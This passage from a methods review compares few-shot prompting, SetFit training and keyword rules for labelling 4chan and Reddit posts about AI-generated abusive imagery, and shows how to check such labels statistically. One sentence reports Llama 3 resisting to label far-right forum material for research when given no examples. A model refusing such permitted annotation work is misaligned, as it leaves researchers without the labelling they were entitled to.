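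Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, sorted 122,506 Reddit conversations about AI into eight themes. They hand-coded 900, kept 300 for testing and used the other 600 as a pool for retrieving up to five similar examples. In their methods section, they describe retrieval as part of the final system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an appendix, they say it brought minimal improvement with an earlier Claude model and that they left it out. It is unclear which account is right, but the study offers little support for retrieval either way.

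Retrieval would probably work even worse on 4chan. The hand-coded posts most similar to "please" are other posts that read "please", and whether each one is a request depends on its image and thread. To be useful, the comparison would have to include that context as well as the words.

Bonagiri and colleagues also found that placing the most similar example last, next to the new post, helped the GPT models but not Mistral or Llama. Choosing examples by similarity alone generally worked better than forcing equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. This is weak evidence about fixed examples, where the mix of labels is the same for every post and could bias every answer toward the same label. Matatov and colleagues' prompt for comments by other users has five examples that imply AI and three that mention it without implying it. They went on to label 7,322 comments as implying AI and 10,635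 as mentioning it without implying it, but didn't test whether a different mix of examples would have changed those totals.

### Adding context

Liu and colleagues found that adding context improved labelling much more than retrieval did. When they included comments from Reddit's bots with each conversation, accuracy rose from 56% to 81% and macro F1 from 34% to 77%. These comments often depend on the type of post. For instance, one asks people to share the prompt behind an image, so it appears mostly under posts that show off AI images. The language model was therefore relying partly on how someone else had already sorted the posts.

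On 4chan, a thread's opening post can do a similar job when it states the thread's purpose. This works best in short threads like those on Adult Requests. In the much longer threads on /b/, the opening post would help much less in interpreting a message three hundred posts later, and the post being answered would probably be more useful. Cui and colleagues' prompt has no field for that post, so the model receives a reply like "same for her" without the message it refers to.

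Images can go into a prompt as a label, a written description or the picture itself. Bonagiri and colleagues compared the last two using YouTube thumbnails. With fourteen examples, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 78.1% from the video's title alone, 73.7% from the title and a machine-written caption of the thumbnail, and 80% from the title and the thumbnail itself. Two open models that received the pictures directly did little better than chance.

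The caption result suggests that a poor summary of an image can be worse than none. Cui and colleagues' explicit or non-explicit label is even shorter than a caption, but it gives the one fact that their rules depend on. Sending the pictures to GPT-4o-mini might have let it distinguish a meme from a photograph of a target, but it would also have meant uploading abusive images to a company whose filters might block them.

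### Reasons, batches and separate questions

Researchers can ask for a label alone or for a reason as well. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dunivin, who found that prompting a model to reason step by step made its coding considerably more reliable. Because a model writes from beginning to end, its reason can affect the label only if the reason comes first. Matatov and colleagues asked for the reason first, while Umansky and colleagues' answer format puts the label first, so the reason justifies a choice already made. Reasons given after the label are still useful for finding mistakes, as long as researchers don't treat them as a record of how the model reached its answer.

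Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) limited answers to 10,000 tokens. One model exceeded the limit on 43 posts in a test of whether posts were rude, and the researchers left those posts out of the analysis. In a count of requests, leaving out posts that a model can't finish labelling would bias the result if they differ from the rest.

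Sending many posts in one prompt saves money because the instructions are sent only once. Matatov and colleagues got identical accuracy with batches of 10 and 100. Gunes and colleagues labelled bill titles in batches of up to 1,000. In more than half of their configurations, some larger batch was more accurate than sending one title at a time, though accuracy fell considerably at 1,000. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on whole conversations and got better results with five per request than with larger batches. Batches can probably be larger when the texts are shorter.

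For 4chan, a batch could consist of consecutive posts from one thread, which would also supply the missing context. But one mislabelled post might affect the labels of its neighbours. Numbering the posts and requiring a numbered answer for each, as Matatov and colleagues did, at least makes skipped posts easy to spot.

Researchers can ask the model about all of a codebook's labels at once or one at a time. Liu and colleagues had the model choose one of eight themes, which would not work for 4chan posts because they often need several labels. Chou and colleagues asked separate yes-or-no questions about rudeness, intolerance and threats. Separate questions let a post have any number of labels and let researchers correct one definition without affecting the others, but twenty labels require twenty requests per post.

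Cui and colleagues split a different task, deciding whether a picture shows a celebrity, into two prompts. With the first, Gemini names the person in a cropped face or answers "Unknown". With the second, it checks that answer against the whole picture. They added the second step because Gemini too often mistook ordinary people for celebrities with a single prompt. The second prompt includes the hint that professional, well-lit photographs are more likely to show celebrities. This is sensible on average, but it could make Gemini more likely to misclassify an ordinary person with a studio portrait or an influencer who posts selfies.

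### Temperature and repeat runs

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model should always choose the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same label. Dwivedi and Soni relied on this and treated their scores as exact. But Gunes and colleagues got different answers from identical prompts at temperature 0, and how much the answers varied depended on the model and the prompt. Chou and colleagues could not set the temperature for the models they used through Microsoft's cloud.

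Researchers can measure how much a model's labels vary by running the same prompt several times. Umansky and colleagues labelled their comments three times at a temperature of 0.2 and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works for any number of coders and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Alpha was 0.948 for hate speech and 0.855 for toxic speech.

These scores are higher than most for pairs of human coders, but the model may have made the same mistake in all three runs. In the study by Umansky and colleagues, changing the prompt had far more effect than rerunning the same one.

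Running several reasonable prompts and reporting how much the count changes is therefore more informative than using one. *Psychologically Potent, Computationally Invisible* (2026) does something similar when classifying social media posts, using few-shot and other prompt variants to check whether the pattern of errors depends on one wording. Cui and colleagues report results from a single prompt, so it is unclear how much their figure of 21.00% would change if the prompt were reworded.

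### Open-weight and proprietary models

Researchers can run an open-weight model themselves, but not a proprietary one such as GPT-4o-mini. Chou and colleagues compared three open-weight models with four proprietary ones (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) on posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. The open-weight models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. All seven models received a definition but no examples.

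| | Open-weight | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81–97% | 72–98% |
| Specificity | 91–100% | 93–99% |

The ranges overlap almost completely. In the test for rude posts, the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91% of posts, about as often as the human annotators did. The comparison is imperfect because Chou and colleagues counted a post as a violation whenever a provider's safety filter blocked it. They also excluded replies and posts with images or links, the kinds of post that make 4chan hard to label.

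*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) covers newer models and finds a clearer gap between them. On one task, Claude Opus 5 labelled 62% of items correctly, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each labelled 50% correctly. The open-weight models DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 31B, Llama 4 Scout and Kimi 2.6 scored between 43% and 46%. On another task, Opus 5 scored 39%. Models that score about the same on clear yes-or-no questions may differ on harder ones, and even the strongest can do badly on some codebooks.

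Opus 5 cost about $5.04 per thousand items on the first task, compared with 4 cents for DeepSeek V3.2. At those rates, labelling all 80,366 posts from Adult Requests would cost roughly $405 with Opus 5 or $3.50 with DeepSeek V3.2. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of paying people to hand-code a sample, so price is a poor reason to choose a less accurate model unless researchers plan to run many prompts many times.

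Privacy and repeatability are better reasons to use an open-weight model. Cui and colleagues say they shared their data with no external parties, but their system sends the text of posts to GPT-4o-mini, and pictures of the people targeted to Gemini and a commercial image detector. They presumably regard this as processing rather than sharing, though the people in the pictures might disagree. Researchers could avoid the issue by running a model on their own computer.

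A company can also change or withdraw a hosted model. Umansky and colleagues name the version they used, dated 18 July 2024, so others can request it while it remains available. Cui and colleagues give no dated version of GPT-4o-mini, and their celebrity classifier uses a preview release of Gemini 3 Flash. Companies usually replace preview releases. Researchers who keep a copy of an open-weight model can rerun the same prompt on it years later.

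## Training a small classifier on a few hundred posts, and keyword rules

"Few-shot" can mean either prompting a model with a few examples or training it on them. Only training changes the model's weights, so a trained model can label new posts without seeing the examples again. Medeiros and colleagues trained SetFit, rather than prompting a language model, to assign the actor and action labels, because single words rarely show what a poster is trying to do. They used keyword rules for resources and harm magnifiers, since a link to a file-sharing service looks much the same whoever posts it.

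### How SetFit turns a few posts into many pairs

SetFit starts with a sentence transformer, a model that converts a text into a list of several hundred numbers, known as an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

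General similarity between texts often doesn't match the categories in a codebook. *Sentence Transformers Finetuning (SetFit)*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains the SetFit software, gives the example of three sentences about a man cycling to work, a man driving to work, and Peter cycling to a beach party. An ordinary embedding model groups the two commuters, but a researcher sorting texts by mode of transport needs to group the two cyclists. On 4chan, "does anyone have the guide?" and "here's the guide" are about the same thing, but the first comes from a requester and the second from an educator.

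*Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) introduced SetFit to correct this with very few examples. SetFit pairs up the labelled texts and gives each pair a target of 1 if their labels match and 0 if they don't. The model embeds both texts, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between their cosine similarity and the target. This gradually pulls the embeddings of texts with the same label together and pushes the others apart.

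The program then embeds each labelled text once more and fits a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(w · x + b)</sup>)

Here x is a text's embedding, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the label applies to the text. To label a new post, the program embeds it, calculates p, and normally assigns the label if p is above 0.5.

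Pairing posts produces more training examples from a small sample. With 8 posts in each of two classes, there are 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 same-class pairs per class, or 56 in all, and 8 × 8 = 64 cross-class pairs. The 16 posts therefore yield 120 pairs. (Hugging Face's guide gives 92 because it counts the same-class pairs in only one class.) By default, the software repeats some pairs of the less common kind until there are equal numbers of both, according to Hugging Face's *SetFit Sampling Strategies*, so one pass through the data would use 128 pairs.

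These 120 pairs add no human judgement beyond the 16 labels. If the coders mislabel one post, 15 of the pairs include that post.

Tunstall and colleagues compared SetFit with ordinary fine-tuning of a model three times its size. With eight examples per class, SetFit's average score over five datasets was 62.3, against 43.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. With 64, the scores were closer, at 75.3 and 69.7. They repeated each test with ten random training samples, and the results sometimes varied widely. On a set of Amazon reviews, SetFit scored 40.3 with eight examples per class, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A researcher who hand-codes only one sample can't tell whether it produced an unusually good result.

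*Signals and Queries* (2026) reports that SetFit, which adjusts the embeddings, did no better than logistic regression on unchanged embeddings when each classifier had 20 examples. How well the examples covered the possible cases mattered more than the choice of classifier or embedding model. For 4chan, this suggests using spare time to find unusual posts to hand-code.

### SetFit on the /b/ thread

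Posts in the /b/ thread can have several labels, so Medeiros and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label (a "one-vs-rest" strategy). The educator classifier, for instance, had 47 posts with the label and 353 without it to learn from.

They trained for 10 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, with a batch size of 32, so the program updated the weights after every 32 pairs. Tunstall and colleagues used one epoch and batches of 16, and one epoch is still the default for this stage in Hugging Face's *Trainer Classes*. The 400 coded posts make 79,800 pairs, so if the program used them all, ten epochs came to about 800,000 comparisons.

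Repetition on that scale can cause overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training posts and does worse on new ones. Serious overfitting would have lowered the scores on the held-out posts, where SetFit's macro F1 was 0.85 for actors and 0.68 for actions. Those scores can't offer much reassurance about labels that hardly ever occur, and some labels were very rare even among the 400 training posts:

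| Label | Hand-coded posts | Pairs sharing the label | Machine-labelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educator | 47 | 1,081 | 3,659 |
| Requester (celebrity) | 39 | 741 | 6,098 |
| Repost | 3 | 3 | 408 |
| Requester (private individual) | 1 | 0 | 190 |

The classifier for requests aimed at private individuals had one positive example, so it could learn only what made that post different from the other 399. According to a guide to multi-label classification from National Taiwan University, one-vs-rest classifiers rarely predict some labels because so few training examples have them. The 190 posts are 0.07% of the collection, which fits that pattern.

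The keyword rules give another reason to doubt the figure. In the hand-coded sample, coders labelled five posts as requesting or sharing images of private individuals, and flagged ten as targeting private individuals in any way. In the machine-labelled posts, SetFit assigned the requesting and sharing labels 220 times, while the keyword rules flagged 1,259 posts. Either SetFit missed many of these posts or the rules flagged too many, and with so few examples both may be true.

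One remedy is to penalize mistakes on rare labels more heavily during training. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect harmful German tweets, weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency. If only one post in 400 had a label, an error on that post would count about 400 times as much as an error on an average post. Weighting makes a classifier more likely to assign the label, but it adds no information about what other requests of that kind look like. Only more hand-coded examples can provide that, and researchers would have to search for them.

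Cui and colleagues also used few-shot training, but on images. Their commercial detector tended to miss photographs in which AI had replaced only the clothing, so they trained a small vision model on 103 originals and their 103 altered versions. It scored a perfect F1 on 42 validation images, but a sample that small would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 93%. The validation images also influenced training, because Cui and colleagues stopped it early to limit overfitting, presumably when the validation score stopped improving. The model later identified 2,363 of the 15,902 abusive images they counted.

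### How the keyword rules work

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, so "sourdough starter" is a 2-gram. Medeiros and colleagues extracted n-grams from the 400 hand-coded posts and scored each one for each category of resource or harm magnifier:

score = tf × idf × uniqueness

Term frequency (tf) is how often the n-gram appears in posts from the category. Inverse document frequency (idf) is lower for n-grams that appear in many posts, and is commonly calculated as ln(number of posts ÷ number of posts containing the n-gram). Uniqueness is the share of the n-gram's occurrences that fall in the category. They kept the 20 highest-scoring patterns per category, provided each occurred at least twice and had a uniqueness of at least 0.3.

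Suppose we have 400 hand-coded posts from a baking forum, some labelled "equipment", and no n-gram appears more than once in any post.

| N-gram | Posts | Equipment posts (tf) | idf | Uniqueness | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dutch oven | 12 | 10 | 3.51 | 0.83 | 29.2 | Kept |
| oven | 60 | 24 | 1.90 | 0.40 | 18.2 | Kept |
| proofing basket | 1 | 1 | 5.99 | 1.00 | 6.0 | Dropped (occurs once) |
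| thanks | 80 | 8 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 1.3 | Dropped (uniqueness below 0.3) |

The program turns the surviving n-grams into search patterns that ignore capitalization and match only whole words. It would label a post containing "Oven" as equipment, but not one containing only "ovenproof". It would miss posts that refer to equipment as "ovens" or "my old cast-iron pot".

Uniqueness is effectively the pattern's precision in the hand-coded sample. "Oven" passes with 0.40, although 36 of the 60 posts containing it are not about equipment. The cut-off of 0.3 would admit a pattern that is wrong seven times out of ten. The 20 patterns for a category can therefore include very reliable ones, such as the name of a website, and poor ones.

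Precision will usually be lower in the full collection than in an enriched hand-coded sample. Suppose the share of equipment posts in the baking sample is four times that in the forum. For every 36 false matches on "oven", the sample has 24 correct ones but the forum would have only about 6, so the pattern's precision would fall from 40% to 14%. In the enriched /b/ sample, coders applied the label for LoRAs (small add-on files that adapt a model to a particular subject or style) to 17% of posts, while the rules applied it to 4.9% of the whole collection. Part of that difference may also come from posts the rules missed.

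Rules for the smallest categories are based on very few posts. Only two hand-coded posts had the web archive label, so almost any phrase they shared could have become a rule. This does little harm if the phrase is a web address, but it is risky if it is ordinary conversation.

### Prompting, training or rules

| | Few-shot prompting | Few-shot training | Keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little preparation, then a small charge per post | Several hundred hand-coded posts, then almost nothing | Hand-coded posts or an expert's list, then nothing |
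| Privacy | Posts go to a company unless the model is open-weight | Posts stay on the researchers' computer | Posts stay on the researchers' computer |
| Repeatability | Requires the same version of the model | Requires the saved weights | Identical results every time |
| Rare labels | A definition can partly replace examples | Poor without a few dozen examples | Good if the label has distinctive words |
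| Intent | Good if the prompt includes enough context | Good if there are enough examples | Poor |

Computing costs matter less than the table might suggest. Tunstall and colleagues trained SetFit in about 30 seconds for 2.5 cents. Hand-coding takes far longer, and prompting doesn't remove the need for it, because researchers still have to check the labels. Medeiros and colleagues coded 400 posts to build their labeller and another 200 to check it. Cui and colleagues checked their request detector on 200 posts, so prompting saved them perhaps two thirds of the reading.

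Keyword rules are the easiest method for outsiders to inspect, since anyone can read the list and see why a post received a label. But this list would include the names of tools and sites that people use for abuse, so publishing it would help newcomers find them.

A classifier can't infer intent from information missing from its input, whether it is prompted or trained. SetFit gives posts with identical text the same label, so it labels every post that reads "this one" the same way unless its input includes the surrounding exchange. Medeiros and colleagues don't mention including that exchange.

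In *FASCIST-O-METER* (2025), Garrido Veliz, Semmann and colleagues make the closest comparison of accuracy on forum posts. They paid crowdworkers to label 1,000 random posts from two far-right forums as neo-fascist or not, trained several small models on 800 of them, and tested on 100. The best small model, which other researchers had already trained to detect homophobic posts, had an F1 of 0.839, compared with 0.868 for GPT-4o-mini with a few examples in its prompt and 0.853 with none.

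Prompting scored slightly higher, but the test is too small to show that it is better. If the test set had the same mix as the full sample, it contained about 61 neo-fascist posts, and the winning model's advantage in recall amounts to three or four of them. Labelling every post neo-fascist would have scored about 0.76, and none of the models did much better than that. The crowdworkers often disagreed with each other. Several of the large models flagged too many posts, and Llama 3 resisted labelling such material when given no examples, which would be a problem on Adult Requests.

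More recent comparisons suggest that whether prompting can replace a trained classifier depends on how far a label's meaning differs from its ordinary one. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the classifiers in 24 published papers with prompted models. A prompt alone was enough on about a quarter of the test sets, mostly single judgements with plain labels. On the rest, the label's name usually left out some convention that the human coders had followed. With 500 labelled examples, rewording the questions and calibrating the answers closed most of the gap without training the model. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) similarly found that prompted models did well on sentiment, but trained models beat most of them on genres and topics with specific guidelines.

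Trained classifiers can be far more accurate than prompted ones. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports 87.7% accuracy for a small model trained on 33,486 support tickets and 86.3% for a linear model that used only tf-idf word scores. The best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was 47.7% accurate. Its prompt contained label names and a few examples but no definitions, so its low accuracy partly reflects how little information a category name gives. The linear model's accuracy also supports using keywords where the vocabulary is distinctive, although that model learned its word weights from far more than 400 examples.

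The number of examples also matters. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, compared a small prompted model with SetFit and with LoRA training, which adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. On two datasets, prompting was well ahead with two or three examples per class, but at least one of the trained models had caught up by ten. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports 91.1% accuracy for SetFit with eight examples per class, against about 79% for a prompted model with four. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) tested harm detection for two communities and found that training on 40 to 90 examples usually beat putting examples in the prompt.

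These results suggest that prompting works well for a yes-or-no question about requests, and that the more common actor labels on /b/ have enough examples for a trained classifier to be competitive. The rarest labels would probably do better with a prompt containing a careful definition. Neither Medeiros and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues report trying both methods on the same posts. Their published scores can't be compared because Cui and colleagues' 95.0% is accuracy on one yes-or-no question, while Medeiros and colleagues' 0.68 is a macro F1 across many action labels. Running a prompted model on Medeiros and colleagues' 200 held-out posts would be a fair test.

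## Checking the labels against held-out hand-coded posts

The way researchers choose and code the held-out posts can easily add several points to the machine's score, or leave its worst labels untested.

### Choosing and coding the posts

The simplest sound way to choose posts for hand-coding is to draw them at random from the whole collection. Every post then has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample estimates the error rate in the collection. A random draw also spreads the sample over many threads. 200 consecutive posts from one thread would give much less information, because they share the same participants, in-jokes and opening post. Researchers can also draw more heavily from some groups of posts, as long as they record the group sizes and weight the results.

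The coders should label the posts without seeing the model's labels. Seeing them makes no difference on easy posts, but a coder who knows that the model called an ambiguous post a request may well agree, even though they might have accepted the opposite label just as readily. If the sample includes extra posts that the model flagged, researchers should shuffle them in with the rest, because a coder who knows that a batch consists of flagged posts will expect most of them to be requests.

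*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find and describe complaints about AI harms among 5.7 million Reddit posts. Two researchers then marked the model's descriptions, such as who was harmed and how serious the writer seemed to think it was, as correct or incorrect. For three of the six kinds of description, one researcher accepted all 34 labels. The other objected to six of these, and after discussion they counted only two as wrong. The model may have done well, but seeing its answers could also have made the researchers more likely to accept them.

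Keeping the held-out posts out of prompt writing also means not using them to choose between finished prompts. Suppose 20 prompts would each label 85% of posts correctly in the long run. If their errors are unrelated, the best score among them will, by chance, average about 90% on a sample of 200 posts and about 86% on a sample of 3,000.

*Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024) studies violent language on a forum for "incels" (men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate). Two people coded 3,028 posts, and the study used the same posts both to tune the GPT models and to evaluate them. This is a flaw, but with so many posts it probably raised the scores only slightly.

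Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, looked for Reddit communities with rules about AI, which only 1.2% had in late 2024. They hand-coded 100 communities whose rules contained AI-related keywords, and revised a language model's prompt until its labels agreed well enough with the human ones. This is a sensible way to write a prompt, but the resulting agreement figure depends partly on when they stopped revising. A sample drawn by keyword also can't show how often the keywords miss a relevant rule. Both problems are reasons to hand-code a fresh random sample after the last revision.

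Finally, researchers should score each label separately and give an interval for each score. For a proportion such as accuracy, precision or recall, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of posts it is based on, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Unlike the simpler textbook formula, this one still works when the model makes no mistakes. For example, Rowe and colleagues report 100% precision for the model's judgements of how serious the writer thought the harm was, but they checked only eight, so the interval runs from 68% to 100%.

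### The scores for the 4chan labels

Medeiros and colleagues checked their labels on 200 posts that were not among the 400 they used to build the labeller.

| Labels | Method | Macro F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Keyword rules | 0.92 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Harm magnifiers | Keyword rules | 0.92 | 0.88–0.95 |
| Actors | SetFit | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Actions | SetFit | 0.68 | 0.62–0.74 |

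Each figure is an average over several labels, and Medeiros and colleagues don't publish the separate scores, so some labels may hardly work despite the 0.68 average. They say most errors are missed labels, but give no precision or recall to show how large the imbalance is.

The researchers defend their F1 of 0.68 by comparing it with similar work on computer security reports, where the best published F1 was 0.71 and typical scores were between 0.6 and 0.7. The comparison shows that others also find such labelling hard, but not that 0.68 is good enough for counting posts.

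Medeiros and colleagues also don't say how they drew the 200 posts, how many people coded them, or whether the coders saw the machine's labels. If they drew them the same way as the first 400, the sample would contain a larger share of posts about resources than the thread does, and the measured precision would be higher than the precision in the thread. The materials they list as released don't include the held-out posts or their labels.

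The interval for harm magnifiers, 0.88 to 0.95, seems narrow for a random sample. The keyword rules flagged 1.47% of the thread as concerning minors and 0.45% as targeting private individuals, so 200 random posts should contain about three concerning minors and one targeting a private individual. Medeiros and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 200 posts from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score. About 37% of those draws would leave out any given post. If only one post had the label for private individuals, that label's F1 would often be zero or undefined, and the interval would be far wider.

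So the sample was probably not a simple random one, or the score is not an ordinary macro F1. They may have chosen posts to get plenty of both labels, or averaged over posts instead of labels, which gives most of the weight to posts that the rules correctly left without a harm label. A plain proportion of 92% from 200 posts would have an interval of 87% to 95%, which is close to the published one. Either way, 0.92 is weak evidence of how well the rules find posts that target private individuals across the whole thread.

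Cui and colleagues give a single figure for their request detector, an accuracy of 95.0% on 200 random posts (190 correct, with a Wilson interval of about 91% to 97%). The detector classed 21.00% of posts on the board as requests, so answering "no" every time would have scored about 79%. The detector avoids roughly three quarters of the errors this baseline would make, which is a good result but less impressive than 95% accuracy sounds.

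Without precision or recall, readers can't tell what kind of errors remain. If the detector flagged 21% of the sample, as it did on the whole board, it flagged 42 of the 200 posts. The ten errors could then mean quite different things:

| The ten errors | Posts flagged | Real requests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 42 | 32 | 76% | 100% |
| Five of each | 42 | 42 | 88% | 88% |
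| All misses | 42 | 52 | 100% | 81% |

Even if Cui and colleagues had reported precision, 42 flagged posts would have given only a rough estimate. In the middle case, the interval runs from 75% to 95%. They could have narrowed it to about five points either way by coding around 160 flagged posts, which would not have taken much extra work.

Cui and colleagues say they "manually verify" the detector, which could mean that they coded each post without knowing the detector's answer or that they checked its answers for mistakes. They don't say how many people did this, or whether they had already seen any of the 200 posts while writing the prompt. Their released code covers the detectors, and the metadata they offer to other researchers doesn't include the hand labels. Publishing the counts of correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct rejections would have let readers calculate precision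 and recall without identifying anyone.

### Labels that hardly ever occur

A random sample of 200 posts is adequate for a label that applies to a fifth of the posts, but almost useless for rare labels. The table uses the shares that Medeiros and colleagues found with their machine labels, so its figures are only as accurate as those labels.

| Label | Share of posts | Expected in 200 random posts | Random posts needed for 50 examples |
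|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing content | 39.51% | 79 | 130 |
| Requesting an image | 6.27% | 13 | 800 |
| Concerning minors | 1.47% | 3 | 3,400 |
| Educator | 1.30% | 3 | 3,800 |
| Targeting a private individual | 0.45% | 1 | 11,100 |
| Sharing a resource | 0.44% | 1 | 11,400 |
| Requesting an image of a private individual | 0.07% | 0.1 | 74,000 |

A random sample of 200 posts has about a 41% chance of containing none with the label for sharing a resource. Seven of the 16 resource labels would also be expected to appear less than once, so a macro F1 from such a sample would depend heavily on how the software scores labels that never appear.

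Fifty examples is a fairly modest target. If the model finds 40 of 50, its recall is 80%, with an interval of 67% to 89%. If it finds four of five, its recall is still 80%, but the interval is 38% to 96%, which is too wide to be of much use.

Researchers can estimate precision by reading hundreds of posts instead of thousands if they sample according to the machine's label. SetFit labelled 1,241 posts as sharing a resource. Suppose coders read 200 of these and find that 160 are labelled correctly. The estimated precision is then 80%, so about 993 of the 1,241 labels are right.

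Recall is much harder, because the missed posts are somewhere among the other 280,913. Suppose coders read 200 of those as well and find no missed examples. It is tempting to conclude that recall is nearly perfect. But when a random sample of n posts contains no examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, here 1.5%. That would be more than 4,200 missed posts, and recall could be as low as 19%:

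993 ÷ (993 + 4,214) = 0.19

If the coders read 3,000 unlabelled posts and found no misses, the limit would fall to 0.1%, or about 281 missed posts, and recall would be at least 78%. They would probably find at least one, because even with a recall of 80%, 3,000 unlabelled posts should contain two or three misses. Reading the posts would take one person a little over eight hours at ten seconds a post.

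Rowe and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked the filter that reduced their 5.7 million posts to 575,000 about AI harms. Two researchers reviewed 50 posts that the model had flagged and 50 that it had not. They found that 35 of the flagged posts were flagged correctly and that the model had missed one of the unflagged posts. The paper reports a precision of 0.70 (35 of 50) and a recall of 0.97 (35 of 36).

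The precision is fine, but the 97% recall is calculated as if the flagged and unflagged groups were the same size. The full collection had about nine unflagged posts for every flagged one. At the sample's rate of one miss in 50 unflagged posts, about 104,000 posts would be missed, compared with about 400,000 correctly flagged, so recall would be about 80%. That estimate depends on a single missed post. The interval for one in 50 runs from 0.35% to 10.5%, which puts recall anywhere between about 43% and 96%, before allowing for any uncertainty in the precision.

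In a separate analysis of Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues searched 78,308 posts and comments for the names of commercial apps and found 3,683 matches. Two researchers each read 200 of the matches, and 399 of the 400 did mention an app, so precision is close to perfect. Medeiros and colleagues report no similar check of the 74,625 posts and comments that did not match, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some mentions.

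Researchers can find missed posts without reading thousands at random. A SetFit classifier gives each post a probability, so they can sample heavily from the posts that fell just short of the threshold. They can also label the collection with a second method, such as a prompted model, and read the posts where the two disagree. Both approaches should find most of the misses near the boundary. But posts containing a phrase that neither method detects will stay in the large group that both labelled negative, so researchers still need a random sample from that group, and each miss they find there will represent many posts.

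### Comparing the machine with a second person

Researchers can't expect a model to match the hand-coded labels more closely than people match each other, so the fairest comparison is with another human coder on the same posts. F1 works for this because it is the same whichever coder's labels are treated as correct. In the earlier example of two coders who each marked 40 posts as requests but agreed on only 25, the F1 between them is 2 × 25 ÷ (40 + 40), or 0.63. A model that scored 0.68 on such posts would be doing at least as well as a second person, but 0.68 would be a bad score on posts where two people reach 0.95.

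Medeiros and colleagues report an F1 of 0.68 for actions but no human F1 to compare it with. Their coders' agreement of 0.71 is not a direct comparison, because it uses a different measure, covers the whole codebook, and was calculated on the 400 posts used for training. If a second person had coded the 200 held-out posts, the paper could have reported a human F1 next to the machine's for every label.

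*Close to Human-Level Agreement* compares GPT-4's agreement with two human coders to the coders' agreement with each other. The coders reached a kappa of 0.65 with each other, and the best GPT-4 setup reached 0.54 with the first coder and 0.62 with the second. A researcher who had used only the second coder would have concluded that the model was almost as good as a person.

Calderon and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a formal test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Several people code the same posts. Researchers then set one coder aside and check, for each post, whether that coder or the model agrees better with the remaining coders. The post scores +1 if the person did better, −1 if the model did, and 0 if they tied. The scores go into a paired t-test:

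t = (d̄ − ε) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here d̄ is the average score, s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of posts. The test includes the allowance ε because a model is cheaper than a person, so it can be slightly worse and still be worth using. If t is far enough below zero to be statistically significant, the model beats that coder. Researchers repeat the test for each coder, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

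Suppose three people code 200 posts. On 14 of them, the other two coders both agree with coder A and not the model, and on ten they both agree with the model and not A. The average score is (14 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0.02, and the standard deviation is about 0.35. With an allowance of 0.1, t is −3.3 and the model beats coder A. With an allowance of 0.05, t is −1.2 and it doesn't. Because the result can depend on the allowance, researchers should choose it before they see the scores.

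The test can also go badly wrong with rare labels. If 5% of posts are requests and the human coders agree perfectly, a model that always answers "no" will lose to coder A on ten posts out of 200 and tie on the rest. The average score is 0.05, and with an allowance of 0.1, t is −3.2, so the model passes without finding any requests. To avoid this, researchers could run the test on a sample with plenty of requests, or set the allowance well below the label's prevalence.

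This test needs several people's separate labels for each post, which neither 4chan study published. Medeiros and colleagues had two main coders, so removing one would leave just one person to compare with. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a variant for projects in which coders label different posts. Researchers test whether agreement holds up, within a statistical margin, when the model joins the coders, rather than comparing the model with each person on shared posts. This could suit a large 4chan project that divides the reading among several people, although agreement is still a poor guide when nearly every post gets the same label.

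### How other studies checked their labels

Several studies have labelled similar material with language models, and the ways they checked their labels are a useful guide to normal practice. Hoheisel, Meurs and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, sorted about 121,000 opening posts into benign, grey, crime-related and unclear. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, used GPT-5 to classify image-generating models whose descriptions advertised harmful uses.

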